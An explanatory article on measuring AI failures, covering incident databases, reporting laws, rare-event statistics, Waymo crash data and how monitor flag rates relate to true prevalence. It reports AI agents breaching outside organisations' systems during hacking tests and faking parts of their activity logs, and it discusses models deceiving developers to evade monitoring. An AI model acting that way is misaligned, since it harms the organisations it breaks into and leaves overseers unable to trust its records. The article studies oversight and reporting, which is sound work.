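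Disclosure also depended on who bore the harm. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information that the public relies on. A system failure can cost the company money, while harm spread across the public may never do so. All 1,901 incidents were already in a public database, so the 2% can't be used to estimate how many failures are missing from every list. But if the public had relied on companies' filings instead of journalists, campaigners and courts, it would have learned of very few of these incidents.

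### Looking again finds more

The number of incidents on record also depends on whether anyone goes back to look for them. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible and had broken in during an internal test of their hacking abilities (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their AI systems had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces Anthropic's cases to misconfigured tests dating back to April, so some had gone unreported for about three months.

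These incidents happened in tests, not customer deployments, and in OpenAI's case researchers had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The incidents therefore can't show how often an agent working for a customer breaks into somebody's network, but they show how one discovery can lead to others. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, say that after OpenAI's incidents, developers quickly identified similar ones that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

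Different people brought different cases to light. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their cases after OpenAI disclosed its own. Reuters later tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, credits independent researchers, AI companies, the breached companies and government evaluators with making the recent incidents public.

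A chart of these incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden cluster from July onwards, although some happened as early as April. Much of the increase would come from companies and reporters searching harder for incidents.

OpenAI gave outside investigators access to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators' findings can't support a count for the whole year, or even for the whole period in which OpenAI had seen warning signs.

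### Estimating what nobody recorded

Researchers can sometimes use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases both missed. This method is called *capture–recapture*. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one list contains 60 AI incidents and another contains 40, with 12 on both. The first list has caught 12 of the second list's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it has caught the same share of all incidents, then its 60 entries are 30% of the total, which must be 200. As a formula:

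**estimated total = size of first list × size of second list ÷ number on both**

Together the lists contain 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), so the estimate implies that another 112 are on neither.

This works only if incidents on one list are no more likely than others to be on the second. Two databases that both rely on the news violate that condition, because a story prominent enough for one is likely to reach the other. Suppose 500 failures occur and 100 make the news. One database records 60 of those 100 and the second independently records 40, so about 24 appear on both. The formula then gives 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100, which is the correct number of failures in the news but omits the 400 that no journalist covered. If the lists of 60 and 40 in the first example came from newspapers, the true total could be far above 200.

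Mistakes in matching entries can instead make the estimate too high. If an analyst overlooks 4 of the 12 shared incidents because the two databases describe them differently, the overlap falls to 8 and the estimate rises to 300. Such mistakes are more likely when one database records a scandal as a single entry and the other splits it into several.

The public collections differ in coverage. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, gathered 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC, another public collection, and only 47 from the AIID. But the researchers counted these after removing duplicates, and the formula requires the number of duplicates. Even with that number, the estimate would mostly cover incidents that had a chance of reaching the press. A better second list would use a different source,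 such as customers' complaints or a random sample of conversations.

### What the reporting laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop *frontier* models, the most advanced AI models, to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Arnold and Llerena note that these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way.

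The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury to a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls or monitoring. No one has to get hurt, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

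Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. They limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law firm O'Melveny says the public can also report incidents.

The public will see little of what the state receives. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the reports are exempt from public-records requests and that the Office of Emergency Services will write an anonymised or aggregated annual report. According to the text of the law on the legal site Counsel Stack, that annual report goes to the governor and legislature and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

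Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives the default interval as three months. These summaries could inform officials about models that customers can't yet use, but they are confidential and describe risks the company has assessed rather than counting failures that occurred.

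The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of companies. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues note that these reports go to market surveillance authorities, not the public. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act also imposes a reporting duty on developers of general-purpose AI.

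| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's self-driving rule | Companies testing on public roads | Every collision, plus yearly mileage | The DMV and the public |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | State officials, with an annual summary for the governor and legislature |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | A state office that monitors incidents |
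| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and some general-purpose AI | Serious incidents | Public authorities |

The self-driving rule is useful for measurement because a company has to report a scraped bumper as well as a death, and anyone can compare the number of collisions with the number of miles driven. The AI laws have a higher reporting threshold and provide no comparable measure of use. The chatbot error that misled Jake Moffatt about his refund would almost certainly go unreported under all three, because he wasn't injured, the airline doesn't develop frontier models, and a customer-service chatbot is not normally a high-risk system.

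RAISE also misses some systems that could do serious damage. It defines frontier models by the money and computing power that went into training them. Matias and Zhang argue that this definition can't account for agents, whose danger also depends on how independently they act, which tools they have and where people use them. If a company builds an agent on an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run, the model's developer may never learn that something went wrong. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover every company involved in a deployment.

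### The breach below California's threshold

The attack on Hugging Face tested SB 53 within seven months of the law taking effect. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. GovAI uses this as its main example of what is wrong with current laws. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that the disclosures from Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

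Arnold and Llerena had already applied the definition to the breach in July. Because no injuries were reported, only the deception category could apply. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might simply have used every means available to solve the task. The definition also excludes behavior that a test was designed to provoke, but this test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so that condition was arguably met. The hardest condition to establish was that the breach demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, since it had injured nobody and done limited financial damage.

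Their strongest criticism is that a company may need to investigate an incident to find out whether it has to report it, when reporting is meant to prompt the investigation. Later events support this criticism. In late August, after Snow had given the state's view, outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding is relevant to whether the agents deceived OpenAI, but it became public only because OpenAI had chosen to let investigators in.

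A state spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reading of a law about catastrophes, but it means California's reports can't serve as a general record of AI failures. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. If the state receives few reports, outsiders won't know whether few incidents happened, few qualified, or companies failed to report them.

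OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the breach, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with other companies. Its brief makes seven proposals for state and EU law. Mandatory reporting would extend to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and investigators would need more reliable ways to tell whose agent was responsible. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases. Developers would then have to plan repairs, regulators would check that they made them, and other companies would receive the lessons. GovAI also proposes piloting *safe harbours*, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.

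The wider scope would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. The other measures address earlier points at which failures drop out of the record, such as lost logs and uncertainty about which company's agent was involved. If a legislature adopted the proposals, reported incidents would rise immediately, so totals from before and after the change would not be comparable.

### Liability, cost and too many reports

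Companies have a strong reason not to write down what went wrong. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that lawyers for injured people can demand internal records in court, where they hope to find frank accounts of how a product caused harm. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about two thousand other lawsuits awaited the outcome. McGregor says many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident".

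A reporting law without legal protection could make this worse by encouraging companies to investigate less. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a duty to report only what a company finds in a risk assessment. Unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company can avoid reporting by doing a poor one or none at all. Matias and Zhang think RAISE already gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

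IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends safe harbours against liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. But the people harmed may need the same information to win compensation. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, because the two aims call for opposite designs. They suggest separate systems, for example a voluntary one for companies and another through which citizens can prompt an audit. A narrow safe harbour might also work if it stopped plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but still let them sue and use the original logs.

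The burden of reporting is a more manageable problem. According to slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, deadlines should leave enough time for proper analysis. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a simple notice while it deals with an emergency and a full report afterwards. Less urgent incidents could go into periodic reports. OpenAI had already written a voluntary summary in response to the Hugging Face breach, so a short notice to the state would have added little work.

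The objection about over-reporting is stronger when failures are common. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses getting timely information to people who can act on it. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a week and makes a reportable mistake in one out of every 10,000. If each mistake required its own report, the regulator would receive 100,000 a week from one product, and a report about a dangerous new kind of failure could easily sit unread among them. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, for which they already have procedures and political support. That would limit the number of reports but leave out most harms to ordinary users.

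A regulator could require individual reports of rare and serious events, including near misses, and ask for yearly totals of common failures. Arnold and Llerena would already allow companies to combine and anonymise reports. But none of GovAI's seven proposals includes data on exposure, or how much the systems are used, and without it the totals would have the same weakness as the public databases. If companies also had to report how many conversations their chatbots hold and how many tasks their agents attempt, as self-driving companies report their miles, a regulator could at least calculate a rate of known failures. It would still need to check how many failures the companies had missed, for instance by having auditors examine a random sample of conversations. California has since created standards and a registry for independent AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new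 AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, so it may soon have auditors who could do this.

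## What does a count of zero, or of three, show?

Even a complete record supports only weak conclusions when it contains few failures. An operator who finds no failures in 3,000 sessions can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and a rise from three incidents to seven could easily be chance. Small counts become informative when we know how many events to expect. For example, Waymo's robotaxis had about three serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 50. A count of minor failures may be of little use for predicting rare disasters, which often have different causes.

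### No failures in 3,000 sessions

Suppose an airline checks 3,000 sessions with its customer-service assistant, would notice any failure, and finds none. If the assistant fails in a share *p* of sessions, the chance that one session goes well is 1 − p. If the sessions are independent, the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The airline can then work out how high p would have to be for a clean record to have only a 5% chance:

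**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

**p ≈ 3/n**

This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had performed a procedure more than 30 times without a serious complication.

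For the airline, 3/n is 1 in 1,000. This is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower. But if the assistant handles 10 million sessions a day, the clean test is consistent with up to 10,000 failures a day. If the checkers notice only 30% of failures, the bound of 1 in 1,000 covers only the failures they notice. Dividing by 0.3 raises the bound on all failures to about 1 in 300, or 33,000 a day.

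The sessions also have to be independent and resemble real use. Suppose testers produced the 3,000 sessions by asking 30 questions 100 times each, and the assistant nearly always answers a given question the same way. The airline then has closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the bound is about 1 in 10.

Some statisticians object that the rule leaves out what people knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting with a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each failure rate seemed beforehand, and updating it with the results. Suppose the assistant's previous version failed once in 10,000 sessions, and the new version differs only slightly. Pooling the two records gives one failure in 13,000 sessions, a more useful figure for planning than 1 in 1,000. If the airline has switched to a different model, the old record should get much less weight.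 An analyst with no prior knowledge must still choose a prior, and the choice affects the result. Two common priors that are meant to be neutral give average estimates of about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 6,000 for the same clean test.

The paper also warns that cautious upper bounds can distort later calculations. Suppose the airline worries about 20 kinds of failure and assigns each a rate of 1 in 1,000. Adding these rates suggests that one session in 50 could fail. But the test found no failures of any kind, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 for all 20 kinds combined. If the airline used the sum, it would plan for 20 times as many failures as that bound allows.

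### Three incidents, then seven

The usual way to show the uncertainty in a count is to add and subtract about two standard errors. With no events, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that such approximations can't be applied when no adverse events occur. Exact calculations avoid the problem. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, these are the 95% intervals for the number to expect over the same exposure:

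| Incidents counted | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 |
| 64 | 49 to 82 |

The upper limit for zero is 3.7 instead of 3 because these intervals allow for error in both directions.

Suppose an assistant has three incidents one year and seven the next, with equal use in both. If its failure rate stayed the same, each of the ten incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, like a coin toss. The chance that three or fewer would fall in the first year is 176/1,024, or about 17%. A split at least this uneven in either direction has twice that chance, so the exact two-sided p-value is about 0.34.

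If a count rises from three incidents to seven, a newspaper could accurately report that incidents more than doubled, but a steady failure rate would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The rate may still have changed, since the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of nearly half to a fourteenfold rise. Counts of 30 and then 70 would have the same ratio but a p-value below 0.0001.

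Many employers judge workplace safety by counts this small. The standard American measure is the *total recordable incident rate* (TRIR), the number of work-related injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees. If two firms of that size have three and seven injuries, their TRIRs are 3.0 and 7.0. A client might choose the first firm for its safety record, but the difference could be due to chance.

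*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) analysed 17 years of data covering more than a trillion hours of work and found that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random. It concludes that using the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) to compare companies, projects or teams is therefore invalid in nearly every practical circumstance, and it advises against reporting the rate to several decimal places. It also found no discernible association between TRIR and deaths, but deaths are so rare that a modest association would be hard to detect.

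### How many miles without a death?

The rule of three also shows why it is hard to prove that a system rarely kills. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) examines how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. At the time, American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

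Measuring the death rate takes much more driving than setting an upper limit on it. To estimate the rate to within 20%, a researcher needs about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. Showing that one rate is slightly lower than another takes even more miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies would need to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which would take the fleets of 2016 tens or hundreds of years.

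Fleets have grown since then. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 50 million of them since March. At that pace it would still need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion. Its record also includes at least one death, described in the Arizona newspaper report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. In September 2025, a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. That crash belongs in a comparison of all fatal crashes with the human rate, but it is poor evidence about how well the Waymo was driving.

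Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags will still keep many crashes from becoming fatal, and that crashes are common enough for about a million miles to suffice. 100 cars would cover that distance in a year if each drove 10,000 miles. This makes measurement practical, but crash counts can measure how deadly driverless cars are only if their crashes are fatal about as often as human drivers' crashes.

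### The case for counting: robotaxis

Waymo's crash record is the strongest argument for judging a deployed AI system by counts. American regulators require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, and Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, using police crash records and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

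Through March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles in five metropolitan areas. It reports that they had 47 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. These figures imply about three crashes, compared with the 50 predicted by the human benchmark. By the intervals above, a count of three is compatible with an expected number between 0.6 and 8.8. If the human benchmark is accurate, the reduction is therefore between 82% and 99%.

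Injury crashes of any severity are more common, so chance matters less. Waymo's rate was 0.71 per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.91. The estimate has changed little since 2024, when Waymo's researchers found an 80% reduction after only 7.1 million miles. Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Its reviewers could examine the method but not the later totals.

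When Waymo's crash rate is compared with that of human drivers, almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller of the two crash counts. Waymo calculates that once the human comparison group has driven more than 100 million miles, adding billions more barely narrows the uncertainty interval. It is therefore a weak objection that Waymo's mileage is tiny compared with the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

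The figures for individual cities are less secure. Waymo shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it counted none there. The rule of three shows which of those zeros is informative:

| Area | Miles driven | Human benchmark (serious crashes per million miles) | Upper bound for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 0.17 | 0.19 |
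| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0.23 | 0.56 |

Los Angeles is the only city where the upper bound is below the human rate. In Atlanta, the data can't rule out a rate more than twice that of human drivers.

An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached a similar overall conclusion. The researchers worked for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. They read companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is a 68% reduction, with a range of roughly 60% to 76% because of the uncertainty in a count of 64. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the reduction was 76% in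 Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the comparison. Robotaxis often drive empty, so there may be nobody inside to get hurt. Jang (2026) found in the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that among crashes above a severity threshold, someone was injured in 28% of driverless cases and 66% of human ones. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This is a reason for passengers to discount the injury figures when judging their own risk. But empty cars can't explain why Waymo had only 6 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 81 expected from the benchmark.

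People also fail to report many crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.7 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 73% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers. However, it classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, so its newest totals may be missing some. By June, the company reported 55 (95%) fewer serious crashes, which again implies three in total. Apparently, none of the crashes in the extra 50 million miles had been confirmed as serious, but the police reports for those crashes are the most likely to be outstanding.

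Other criticisms concern how far the results apply. The human benchmark includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to make that comparison on the road. Its figures cover surface streets in cities with little snow, and they don't adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars use only roads the company has already mapped.

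The results also provide no evidence about other companies. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox, but neither company published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. A company with a poor safety record has less reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo may not be typical.

### Why minor failures can mislead

A simple total counts a scrape the same as a death, so it would mostly measure minor contact. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported, the collision changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads, across all companies, were serious enough that someone would probably have reported them to the police.

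Leaving out minor events requires a good measure of severity, and even an obvious measure can fail. Crash researchers often count a crash as serious if a vehicle is towed. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle was. The other vehicle had usually hit a stationary driverless car, so damage doesn't explain the difference. Companies tow a driverless car whenever it can't resume driving itself. Counting any tow as a sign of severity makes driverless cars appear to have 10.3 times the human share of serious reversing crashes, while counting only tows of the other vehicle leaves no serious reversing crashes.

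A more dangerous mistake is to assume that few minor events mean a low risk of disaster. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and ignited. The Baker Panel, which investigated safety at BP's American refineries, published its report in 2007. It distinguished *personal safety*, which concerns hazards such as falls and vehicle accidents, from *process safety*, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. The panel found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its process safety was acceptable.

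BP's managers used a lower injury rate to judge hazards it didn't measure, so the rate could have misled them even if it was accurate. Better footwear and handrails reduce falls, which lowers the injury rate, but they don't help a worker notice that a tower is too full.

The belief that minor accidents predict major ones owes much to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers often draw this as a pyramid and conclude that reducing the no-injury accidents at the base will also reduce the major injuries at the top.

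Heinrich's defenders can point out that he was describing accidents that resemble one another. If a worker drops a hammer from a scaffold, it might hit the ground, someone's foot or someone's head. Luck largely determines the severity, so preventing dropped hammers prevents all three outcomes. Harmless drops are also much more common than deaths, so a manager who counts them can detect a problem before anyone dies.

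Critics reply that companies apply the ratio to totals that combine many kinds of accident. Two findings count against that use. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between injury rates and deaths, and injury rates in American construction fell over a decade without a corresponding fall in death rates, according to the trade magazine ENR. The critics are right about mixed totals, but this evidence doesn't refute the narrower claim about accidents with the same cause.

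Waymo's data support both positions. Its injury crashes and serious crashes both fell sharply, as Heinrich would have expected, but the ratio between them changed. In the human benchmarks, there is one serious crash for every 17 injury crashes, while Waymo had about one for every 52. At the human ratio, Waymo's roughly 156 injury crashes would have included about nine serious ones, rather than three. The mix of crashes probably explains much of the difference. Waymo nearly eliminated injury crashes at intersections but only halved rear-end injury crashes, which make up almost half of its remaining injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human benchmark.

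If the airline's assistant sometimes invents a $50 refund, it might also invent a $5,000 one, so a count of small invented refunds is useful evidence about large ones. But the airline could eliminate every refund error by correcting the policy document the assistant reads, without learning whether the assistant can expose passengers' passport details.

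## What does a monitor's flag rate say about how often a behaviour occurs?

A monitor's flag rate is a poor guide to how often a rare behaviour occurs. Companies use monitors to flag conversations because there are too many for people to read. Monitors raise false alarms, and when real cases are rare, most flags are false. Epidemiologists use a formula to calculate the true rate from the flag rate, but for rare behaviours it needs very precise figures for the monitor's error rates. Those rates can also change when the users, the model or the monitor changes. A sudden jump in flags can still be a useful warning.

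### Why most flags are false

A monitor's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless cases it does not flag. Staff who review the flags care more about *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are real.

Suppose the airline's assistant has 10 million conversations and invents a refund in 0.1% of them. That is about as rare as the signs of suicidal planning that OpenAI estimated among 0.15% of its weekly users. The airline's monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%:

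| | Invented refund | No invented refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 99,900 | 107,900 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 9,890,100 | 9,892,100 |
| All conversations | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 8,000 of the 107,900 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value is 7.4%. A manager who mistook the flag rate for the prevalence would report 1.08%, nearly 11 times the true figure. The monitor wrongly flags only 1% of harmless conversations, but there are 999 of those for every invented refund.

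The flag rate also barely falls when the system improves. If engineers halve the number of invented refunds, the monitor raises 4,000 true flags and 99,950 false ones, or 103,950 in total. Flags fall by less than 4%, so the engineers could easily conclude that their fix had failed.

### Working back to the true rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by writing the flag rate as the sum of true and false flags:

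**flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)**

Solving for prevalence gives:

**prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For the airline, the numerator is 0.01079 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.00079 and the denominator is 0.80 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.79. Dividing them gives 0.001, the true prevalence of 0.1%.

Now suppose the airline's analyst believes the specificity is 98.9% instead of 99%. The top line becomes −0.00021 and the estimated prevalence becomes −0.03%, which is impossible. At a specificity of 98.9%, harmless conversations alone would produce about 110,000 flags, more than the monitor raised. The same small mistake matters much less when the behaviour is common:

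| True prevalence | Estimate assuming 98.9% specificity | Estimate assuming 99% (correct) | Estimate assuming 99.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.03% | 0.1% | 0.23% |
| 1% | 0.87% | 1% | 1.13% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 10% | 10.1% |

Few companies could measure specificity precisely enough for the first row. If staff labelled 10,000 conversations as harmless and the monitor flagged 100 of them, the estimated specificity would be 99%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. The corrected prevalence could then be anything from zero to about 0.35%. Estimating specificity to within 0.01 percentage points would take almost 4 million labelled conversations.

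In an East African health study described by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected estimate would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and below zero if two had.

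Some analysts replace negative estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody tests. On a company dashboard, such a zero would look like good news, but it means the assumed error rates don't fit the data or the sample was too small.

People who can label 10,000 conversations could instead skip the monitor and count the invented refunds in a random sample of that size. They would find about 10, which puts the prevalence between roughly 0.05% and 0.18%, a range less than half as wide as the one from the corrected flag rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows when a corrected language model gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. This is most likely when the true rate is near 50%, and for rare behaviours the model has to be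 almost perfect.

The airline could learn more from its monitor by having staff read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they read 1,000 and found 74 invented refunds, they could estimate that between 6,400 and 9,900 of the 107,900 flags were correct, without knowing the monitor's specificity. To find out how many cases the monitor had missed, they would also need to check conversations it didn't flag.

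### The sepsis alert

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for years. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that warns clinicians when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's sensitivity was 33%, its specificity 83% and its positive predictive value 12%. Patient Safety Solutions notes that the model generated alerts for 18% of patients, so the alert rate was more than twice the sepsis rate even though the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

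With these figures, the Rogan–Gladen correction converts an alert rate of 18% into a prevalence of about 6%, close to the true 7%. But small errors in the specificity would change the estimate greatly. If the researchers had put the specificity at 82%, the estimate would have been zero, and at 84% it would have been 12%. This is because the model was only 16 percentage points more likely to raise an alert for a patient with sepsis than for one without. The correction divides by that difference, and dividing by 0.16 multiplies any error in the numerator by about six.

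Epic had reported much better results on the *area under the curve*, a common measure of such models. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers found 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents and other reported data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, and wasn't wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A monitor's error rates therefore depend on what the people checking it count as a real case.

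Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. It performed better than the old version at every site. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its specificity ranged from 83% to 96%. Its positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

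At Michigan, the new version of the sepsis model caught almost twice the share of cases that the old one did in 2021, with the same 83% specificity. But its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were real, rose only from 12% to 13%, because sepsis was rarer in the new study, at 4.1% of encounters. If sepsis had been as common as in 2021, the positive predictive value would have been about 21%. A hospital that judged the model only by this measure would have missed most of the improvement.

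The 60% figure also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught to about 42%.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the unit of counting. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold many times. Counted per encounter, 13% to 26% of alerts were real, but sepsis followed within four hours of only 2% to 4% of individual high scores. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

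### How accurate are language-model judges?

Companies increasingly use one language model, known as a *judge*, to grade another's output. In recent measurements, judges' performance ranges from good to nearly useless, depending on the task.

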